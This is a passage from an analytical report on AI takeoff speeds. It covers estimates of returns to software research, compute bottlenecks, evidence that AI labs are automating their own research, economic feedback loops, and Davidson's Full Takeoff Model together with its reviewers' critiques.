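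The exponent *λ* describes how much it helps to have more people working at once. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If it is 0, a team of constant size improves software by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

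Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which is *δ* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. This rate stays constant only if *R*^*λ* grows as fast as *A*^*β*, which means software efficiency grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research effort. The ratio *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is 2, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency twice.

### When AI does all the research

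Suppose AI takes over all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of software becomes proportional to

**A^(λ − β)**

If *λ* is larger than *β*, *r* is above 1 and each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, improvements get harder faster than the AI workforce grows, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, software grows at a constant rate.

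*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

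This result depends on *λ* as well as *r*. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but Jones's equation normally limits *λ* to at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If *λ* were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, *λ* − *β* would fall from 0.39 to 0.14, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 3.7 years. An estimate of *r* above 1 therefore implies that progress will accelerate, but it doesn't determine how quickly.

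The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI able to match expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than current models.

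### Estimates of r

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software improved in some area with how fast research effort there grew. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and concluded that software alone could plausibly sustain an acceleration. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made later estimates. Tadepalli compares these with his own figure and with one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

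| Estimate | Area | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Tadepalli | running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

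Most central values are above 1, but most ranges include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and that experiments would do most to improve it.

One problem is how to count research effort. Ho and Whitfill used the number of different authors who had published in a field. If ideas from a neighbouring field drove some of the progress, and that field was growing at a different rate, their estimate is wrong.

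The growth of compute is a more serious problem. Chan and colleagues point out that if past software progress depended on it, *r* would be lower once chips were scarce. Most of the estimates also measure the fall in compute needed to train a model, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

Other omissions make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out what developers gain after the main stage of training, for example by giving a model better tools. They also treat more capable AI as equivalent to more copies of weaker AI, although an exceptional researcher may be able to do things that no number of mediocre ones could. I see no good way to add up these errors, and they are large enough that the true value of *r* could be above or below 1.

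### How fast algorithms have improved

The numerator of *r* is itself disputed. Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli collect estimates that range from almost no improvement to a tenfold improvement each year:

| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1× | none given |
| Training small language models | 1.5× | none given |
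| Training language models at frontier scale | 2.5× | none given |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Running open models on science questions | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| All algorithmic progress behind METR's time horizons | 3.6× | 2–37× |
| All algorithmic progress, in a 2026 estimate | 10× | none given |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Prices for a given level of AI performance have fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but partly because hardware became cheaper and developers spent more on training to make models cheaper to run.

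These differences matter even if research never accelerates. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers cross a 10,000-fold gap in 4.6 years if software improves 1.5-fold a year, and in 2.4 years if it improves tenfold a year.

The three lowest figures come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help large models more than small ones provided a factor of 2,700, and everything else provided a factor of about 2.6. If developers had stopped enlarging their training runs in 2012, they would have missed most of the gain.

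This does not prove that algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods suited to large training runs because they expected runs to grow. With a fixed number of chips, they would have had more reason to look for other methods. The historical data cannot show how much they would have found.

### Whether experiments hold research back

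Even millions of automated researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests take computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative prices changed. If companies buy much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, the two can probably replace each other, but if the mix hardly changes, companies probably need both.

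Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily researchers and compute replace each other depends on how compute is measured. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that one easily replaces the other. When they counted only how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could run, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more compute.

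Forethought calculates an intermediate case in which the exponent *p*, which describes how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, is −0.2. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. This maximum speedup drops quickly as *p* falls. Giving compute and researchers equal weight reproduces Forethought's figure, and with the same weights the maximum is 4 times at *p* = −0.5 and only about 1.3 times at *p* = −3.

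Better algorithms might raise the ceiling by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If each experiment needs half as much compute, a team can run twice as many on the same chips. However, Chan and colleagues note that this does not help if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Better algorithms would then allow a more capable frontier model, and the experiments would have to be correspondingly larger.

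Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, so not every useful experiment has to be near frontier scale. No one knows whether small experiments are enough for the most valuable discoveries. A company could find out by giving some teams more compute and others more researchers, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, but that would be expensive.

Research could also be limited by the generation time, which is how long it takes to build an improved AI system and put it to work on the next one. In Jones's equation, progress after full automation becomes infinitely fast at a definite date if *r* is above 1. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, each generation may be a much larger improvement than the last, but capabilities cannot become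 infinite in a finite time.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes only about 16 days. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would have to be roughly 50 times as efficient as the previous one to maintain that pace. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

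### When AI does only part of the research

So far this section has covered the case where AI does all the research. Until AI can do that, the tasks that still need people limit how much it speeds up research, just as they limit economic output when AI automates part of the economy. Tadepalli's model describes this stage, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed number of chips for running AI. In the model, progress can accelerate only if AI improves fast enough in two ways.

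For automated research to keep speeding up AI progress, AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, because otherwise the tasks left to humans eventually limit the pace. AI also has to become cheaper to run. Otherwise, developers could assign AI to more tasks but would have no more AI systems to do them, so total research effort could never exceed that of the existing people and AI systems combined.

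Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each of these, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. For the cost of running AI, he divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff:

**return on efficiency = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07**

The growth rates for efficiency and for staff at leading AI companies are both continuous yearly rates. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and staff about 2.4-fold. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the price of running open models.

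The other return is harder to calculate because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length. He then estimates how much working time goes into longer tasks. The formula is

**return on capability = (k × s × g) / [(1 − σ) × 0.86]**

The time horizon's growth rate, *g*, is 1.93, so the horizon doubles every 131 days. About 46% of that growth comes from software, so *s* is 0.46. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, is 0.61, the value in GATE. The parameter *k* describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At Tadepalli's value of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. These values give a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

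This margin is uncertain. Tadepalli estimated *k* from tasks that took people more than four hours, but METR's data include only 15 such tasks whose length METR had measured. The longest took 18.5 hours, while research projects often take months. When he included tasks of one to four hours, *k* fell to 0.52, which reduces the return to about 1.4. Also replacing GATE's elasticity with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software work would reduce the return to about 0.7, and progress would not keep accelerating.

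To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence and his model leaves out experimental compute.

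That omission could change the result. One estimate he cites includes compute for experiments in research effort, which raises the growth rate of effort from 0.86 to 1.15. Dividing 0.92 by 1.15 gives a return on efficiency of only 0.8. The model also omits a factor that would work in the other direction, the possibility that AI could judge research ideas better than any person.

The rate of efficiency progress matters most in the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Measuring this rate accurately would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

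### How much current AI speeds up research

Cunningham and colleagues use a different test. They ask how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable, and whether that is enough to produce the next improvement of the same size. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

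**return to research × gain in research effort per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1**

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. From the relationship between compute and scores, they estimate that making software *e* times (about 2.7 times) as efficient adds 6.5 points. The gain in research effort therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would have to be about 15% more productive with the newer model to meet the condition.

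The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only about 4%. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold for the average gain per point to reach the threshold. But recent points may have added more than the average, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

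The threshold depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If software improves tenfold a year and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed it, but the 4% estimate would not. So the finding that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration is plausible but uncertain.

### Why the two calibrations differ

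Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. both find that software efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, which gives a return of roughly 1. Their estimates differ mainly in the stage of automation they describe.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps research now, while people still do much of it. Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens if AI keeps taking over tasks at its recent pace. In his model, an explosion could follow years later even if current AI contributes very little, so a shortfall today is compatible with his finding that an explosion occurs in about half the simulations.

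They also use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues rely on what researchers said about their own productivity. Tadepalli infers the benefit of more capable AI from the length of the tasks it can do, which requires more assumptions but lets him use several years of data. If AI does better on METR's tasks than on real research, his method will overstate AI's contribution.

A second formula in Cunningham and colleagues' paper estimates the gain per point by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That number reflects how much better AI has to be to replace a given number of extra copies. By this estimate, running AI would have to take up at least half the research budget, and possibly all of it, for the gain per point to reach 15%. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research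 compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not give the starting level.

### Laboratory reports and independent tests

AI companies report rapid automation of their own research. Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by how much staff time it takes. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of this work under high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make the underlying ratings and has not published the list of tasks, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

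If AI had fully automated 26% of research work, bottlenecks in the rest would limit researchers to at most about 2.2 times their previous output with GATE's elasticity, or about 1.5 times with the elasticity for software work. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would therefore require AI to help a great deal with the other 74% too. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller self-reported gains, between 1.4-fold and twofold.

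OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities.

Other researchers have tested whether AI can do whole research projects, with mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an early system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of four other attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

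Companies' own tests also show mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at improving a program's performance, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but do badly at complex debugging. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

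There is also evidence that AI is improving at research judgement. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next with those of human researchers, models from 2025 did better half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64% of the time. Choosing the next step well is useful, but it is different from choosing a worthwhile question and recognising whether the answer is right.

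Together, these reports are strong evidence that AI is speeding up some AI research, but weak evidence about the overall pace of research. Lines of code and completed tasks measure activity rather than progress, and researchers can badly misjudge their own productivity.

### Feedback through hardware and the economy

Besides improving software, AI can help design chips, and the revenue it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, models how such effects combine, using a network in which progress in one area can speed up research in others. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the result, automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

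Davidson and his co-authors test whether a network accelerates by building a matrix of how strongly each part raises the growth of every other part. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of the feedback, and growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1. The network can therefore accelerate even if no individual loop is strong enough to cause acceleration on its own.

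Cunningham and colleagues apply this method to AI, adding the effects of two economic loops to that of the software loop. More capable AI can raise output. The extra output can fund more training compute and data, which make AI more capable directly, and more research compute, which improves algorithms. They estimate that the software loop supplies at most about 0.6 of the 1 it needs, because 9% is about three-fifths of 15%. The economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4.

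It is unclear how much AI's economic gains now fund further AI development. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money they spend comes from investors, so revenue growth does not directly measure this feedback. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not yet affected their firm's productivity or employment. Economic feedback is also slower than software feedback, because companies have to build chip factories and data centres.

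These loops matter most to the three claims once AI has large economic effects. If AI added $10 trillion a year to output, economic feedback would be stronger than it is today. Combined with software research, that feedback might sustain an acceleration even if software research alone never could.

### Faster research on some abilities

Faster algorithmic progress may not bring AGI closer at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that make AI useful throughout the economy. AI can test a faster training method within hours and learn from the result, but it may take years to find out whether a medical treatment works or a business plan succeeds. AI could therefore become extremely good at mathematics and programming while improving slowly at other work.

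An acceleration might also end once the easiest improvements have been made. Suppose two necessary steps each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The run then needs just over half its original compute, and further work on the same step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

Because AGI needs the broad abilities too, research could speed up greatly before AGI without shortening the interval by the same amount. But the uneven progress might not last, because AI that is very good at research could discover ways to learn from much less data, which would help with the tasks where feedback is slow.

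### How much acceleration a short interval requires

Davidson's argument requires only that automated research bring AGI forward enough that it does not take decades to arrive, which could happen without an intelligence explosion. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Someone who accepted these estimates could still expect a smaller acceleration.

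A one-time gain in productivity would not make much difference. If researchers became permanently four times as productive, then with *r* at 1 in the research equation, software would eventually be four times ahead of where it would have been, or about 15 months of progress if software normally triples each year. To keep progress above its usual pace, AI has to keep taking over more of the work.

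Between 20%-AI and AGI, it would. If AI went from doing 20% of research tasks to 95%, the work that each human researcher could support would rise at least 16-fold. With *r* at 1, software would eventually become 16 times as efficient as without automation, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. Subtracting this from a gap of four orders of magnitude gives the following times:

| Growth in training compute and software | Without automated research | With automated research |
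|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5× a year, software triples | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Compute grows 1.5× a year, software triples | 6.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Compute grows 1.5× a year, software slows with it | 13.5 years | 9.4 years |

The calculation counts only the minimum gain from automation, but it also ignores the delay before extra research improves software. Automation shortens the interval by about 30% in this calculation, less than the 2.5-fold shortening in the Full Takeoff Model. If *r* were only 0.5, automation would contribute 0.6 orders of magnitude, and the slowest case would take about 11.5 years.

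Even this modest contribution makes a long interval harder to defend. If budgets are nearly flat and software progress slows along with compute, a gap of about six orders of magnitude is enough for the interval to last 20 years. Adding automated research with *r* at 1 raises the required gap to about seven.

If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate were right and research depended entirely on large experiments, automation would contribute almost nothing, and the interval would be as long as in the middle column of the table. For a gap of four orders of magnitude, that is still less than 14 years.

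## How long the interval lasts when the parts run together

In Davidson's argument, automation speeds up research, research makes the next training run larger, and a larger run makes more automation possible. Calculations with constant growth rates leave out this feedback, but the Full Takeoff Model includes it. The model's median takeoff time is about three years. That result depends heavily on a few inputs that Davidson had to guess in 2023, and later evidence has made some of them out of date.

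### One step of the simulation

The simulation advances in short time steps. Each step starts by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them, and the model interpolates between these two points. The model also checks whether there are enough chips to run AI in place of the people who do those tasks, and there almost always are.

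Automation then raises both economic output and the amount of research done. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks might already do 40% of the tasks in AI research. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining 60% and get at least 1.67 times as much done. If companies have also doubled their research staff, the two gains multiply, and total research effort is at least 3.3 times as large.

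Davidson used past data to estimate how much progress this effort produces. Each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, which is within the range of later estimates of *r*. Each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Hardware and software still improved at similar rates, because cumulative spending on hardware research was growing by only about 5% a year and would take 14 years to double. Physical limits also restrict what AI can contribute. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGI without any additional equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the limit is the computing power available for experiments.

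Spending on the largest run changes last, following the assumed growth rates before and after wake-up and the growth of the economy. If software efficiency rises by 60% over a year, FLOP per dollar by 30% and spending by 50%, effective compute grows 3.1-fold. Starting from 10³² FLOP, that covers about an eighth of the distance to AGI, measured in orders of magnitude. AI can now do somewhat more than 20% of tasks, so research and output grow a little faster in the following year.

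### From eight years to three

Davidson reached his median in stages:

| Calculation | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Simple growth rates, no automation | 8 years |
| Full model with best guesses, no automation | 12 years |
| Full model with best guesses and automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 random draws | 3 years |

The simple calculation divides a gap of four orders of magnitude by an average growth rate of 0.5 orders a year, which gives eight years. Takeoff would last roughly that long if companies kept building better AI but used it only for demonstrations.

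The full model adds complications that lengthen the interval to about 12 years. For example, better chip designs take time to reach the market because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade their factories or build new ones. Researchers also duplicate some of each other's work.

Automation then cuts the time to about five years. This is a much larger reduction than the roughly 30% from counting only the minimum gain in software research. In the full model, automation also improves hardware and enlarges the economy, and companies can run far more AI researchers than they have human employees. After wake-up, up to about 20% of the world's computing power goes to running AI for software research.

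The last reduction, from five years to three, comes from varying the inputs. Excluding combinations of inputs that would have made the AI of 2023 implausibly capable narrows the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude, which shortens takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortens it by about one more year, because AI progress would already be fast when 20%-AI arrived.

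### The spread of results

For each input, Davidson chose a best guess, a value that would make takeoff slower and a value that would make it faster. Each simulation had an even chance of drawing an input from either side of the best guess. Some inputs were correlated. For instance, if investment in software research grew quickly in a simulation, investment in hardware research usually did too.

The table gives the resulting takeoff times, along with a second set that uses a lower median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP and Davidson's own beliefs after adjusting for the model's limitations:

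| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower requirement | Davidson's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |
| 99th | 28 years | 20 years | none given |

In the main simulations, the chance of an interval longer than 20 years is between 1% and 10%. This probably understates the chance, because the percentiles include only simulations that reached 100%-AI by 2100. Between 10% and 20% of the main simulations did not, and some of those may have reached 20%-AI decades before 2100.

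The extremes are uncertain for other reasons too. Davidson thinks he correlated the inputs too strongly, which exaggerates the probability of both very short and very long takeoffs. But he also kept every input between his chosen slow and fast values, which rules out some extreme results.

His own estimates are more spread out than the simulations. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for delays in deploying AI, moving workers to other tasks and collecting training data. He did not account for an unusually large effort to slow down for safety. At the 90th percentile he lengthened takeoff by more than 30%, from 12.5 years to 20. So although he argued that the three claims are hard to hold together, he still gave about a 10% chance to a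 takeoff of 20 years or more.

Takeoff is longer when measured by AI research tasks instead of tasks in the whole economy. The median is 4.3 years in the main simulations and five years in Davidson's own estimate. AI can do 20% of research tasks earlier than 20% of all tasks, so the interval starts while progress is still relatively slow.

### What the result depends on

When Davidson varied one input at a time, the training requirement for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The penalty for having more researchers work at once and the returns to software research came next. Three inputs mattered somewhat less: how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the remaining human tasks hold research back, and how far extra thinking time can replace training.

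This ranking holds the other inputs at their best guesses, so it can miss interactions. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer suggests averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and testing inputs in pairs. For example, the penalty for adding researchers matters a great deal if AI can do most research, but little if it can do hardly any.

The two most influential inputs are also the least certain. The next two largely determine how strongly progress accelerates near the end, which the model's median doubling times show:

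| Years before 100%-AI | Software efficiency doubles every | FLOP per dollar doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 years | 3.1 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |

Better software and cheaper chips together add about a quarter of an order of magnitude a year five years before 100%-AI, and about 2.5 orders of magnitude a year one year before it. These sums are rough because Davidson took the median of each quantity separately, but at these rates developers cross much of the gap in the last two years. For the interval to last decades in this model, AI would have to do a considerable share of research for most of that time without doing enough to cause the final acceleration.

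In Davidson's model, world output is already growing by more than 8% a year five years before 100%-AI. He warns that the model's economic growth is almost certainly too fast because firms in it deploy AI without delay.

### An arithmetic test of the three claims

The conflict between the claims doesn't depend on all the details of the simulation. An interval's length is the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it, so any proposed length implies a growth rate. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow each year:

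| Effective FLOP gap | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 4× | 2× | 1.6× |
| 9 orders of magnitude | 7.9× | 2.8× | 2× |

Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude in 30 years requires growth of only about 36% a year. Better chips alone have recently raised the number of operations a dollar buys by about 49% a year. If that continued while training budgets stayed flat and software did not improve, developers would cross the gap in about 23 years. A 30-year interval would therefore require hardware progress to slow as well.

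A larger gap allows faster growth, but only up to a point. In Davidson's simple calculation, once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips, effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 12 orders in 30 years. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP and 20%-AI requires more than 10²⁷, the gap is less than nine orders. Even if AGI required 10³⁸ FLOP, the gap would be less than 11 orders.

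An interval of 20 years is less clearly impossible. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, it requires a gap of eight orders, so if AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP, 20%-AI would need only 10²⁸. That seemed possible in 2023. Since then, the effective compute of the largest known training run has reached between 2 × 10²⁷ and 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, depending on how fast algorithms have improved. If current AI falls short of 20%-AI, a gap of eight orders is now plausible only under the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, which puts that run below 10²⁸. The rate of 0.4 orders a year also assumes no help from AI, but such help would be hard to avoid for 20 years if AI were transforming the rest of the economy.

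*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides by Davidson, does the same division with different numbers. His median case has a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude and growth of 1.3 orders a year, which gives about three years. His conservative case has a gap of eight orders and growth of 0.5 a year, which gives 16 years.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that he could hardly get the full model to produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI required at least 10³⁸ FLOP. The best-guess scenario, which crosses four orders of magnitude in five years, helps explain why. At that average speed, a takeoff longer than ten years needs a gap of more than eight orders of magnitude between 20%-AI and AGI. The gap also has to start well beyond the AI of 2023, which Davidson judged unable to automate even 1%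 of tasks. If 20%-AI requires 10³⁰ FLOP, adding eight orders of magnitude gives 10³⁸.

This finding comes from varying the settings of one model, so it cannot rule out a long interval caused by something the model omits. The interval could last more than ten years even with a lower training requirement if AI companies could not get the data needed for the last few tasks, or could not earn enough from their products to pay for larger training runs.

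### What the model leaves out

Davidson acknowledges most of the important omissions. Delays in deploying AI and in moving workers to other tasks would slow takeoff by reducing how much AI helps developers before AGI. Davidson expects these delays to be shorter in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because customers and regulators have less influence there.

He partly allows for deployment delays by choosing a smaller effective FLOP gap. The outside reviewer doubts that this works. A smaller gap and a deployment delay may both shorten the period between two levels of automation, but they have different effects on what happens during it. A deployment delay that never falls below a month would stop software progress from accelerating without limit, as a fixed generation time would, but a smaller gap would not. The reviewer recommends modelling the delays directly.

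The model also assumes that AI improves smoothly as training runs and research grow. Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a substantial jump near human-level ability, defined as more than ten years' worth of earlier progress happening at once. Such a jump could carry AI across even a wide gap almost immediately. A shortage of training data or practice environments, which the model also ignores, could instead slow AI down. The model also assumes, rather than derives, how investment grows after wake-up.

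### What the outside reviewer concluded

The reviewer calls Davidson's report close to the best that this kind of analysis can achieve, but compares it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The most serious criticism concerns how Davidson estimates the effective FLOP gap. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, evidence about brain size and language models gives only lower limits, because neither covers the full variety of work that people do. If one source suggests a gap of at least two orders of magnitude and another at least four, the estimate should be at least four, but Davidson's approach comes closer to averaging them. A wider gap would make takeoff slower.

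The reviewer's objection to how Davidson measures algorithmic progress points the other way. In his model, a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor in a small run as in a large one. The reviewer cites a comparison between transformers, the design behind current language models, and the older LSTM networks. An LSTM matched a transformer when

**LSTM compute / C₀ = (transformer compute / C₀)^1.18**

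Here *C₀* is the training run size at which the two designs perform equally well, about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or about 150, between a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 10³⁶. Three more advances of this kind would make algorithms several million times more effective at the scale of AGI than they appear in tests on smaller models.

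Later experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues support the general point, since most of the gains they measured came from changes that help large models more than small ones. But the reviewer extrapolates across 12 orders of magnitude, and nobody can check whether the relationship continues that far.

Overall, the reviewer expects a faster takeoff than Davidson does, because a new technique for prompting or combining models could quickly bring AI to human level. If no such technique appears and Davidson's model describes progress well, the reviewer expects takeoff to be slower than it predicts, because the gap is probably wider. The reviewer also wants more validation of the model, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing its predictions with what happened over the following ten years.

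### Kannegieter's five arguments

Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* accepts the feedback between automation, investment and research, but gives five reasons to expect AGI later:

- **Data.** AI-generated text could contaminate the internet pages that developers train on, while lawsuits, professional bodies and publishers could restrict access to other material.
- **Abstract reasoning.** Methods from 2020 might never generalise well enough for jobs where mistakes are dangerous, however much compute developers use.
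- **Economic growth.** Automation might raise output less than Davidson assumes, leaving less money for research and training.
- **Too many researchers.** Extra researchers might add much less than Davidson assumes.
- **Taiwan.** A Chinese invasion could stop production at TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The first two could lengthen the interval considerably if they mainly affected the last tasks before AGI. Healthcare is a plausible example, since doctors' organisations might restrict the use of medical data and the field accounts for 18% of US output. The evidence that AI reasons poorly is weaker than it was in 2023, when Kannegieter cited studies in which language models failed at formal logic and mathematics. Reasoning models now do better, as METR's results on hours-long software tasks suggest. AI still does badly at some complex work, so the argument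 may still hold for the hardest tasks, but it no longer applies to reasoning in general.

The economic argument is correct that the model has a gap. Davidson assumes that AI at least matches people's output on every task it takes over, but a bank may replace a good trader with a worse automated one that costs much less, raising its profits while producing less. The effect on the interval is probably small, because in the model one percentage point less economic growth reduces the growth of training budgets by only one percentage point.

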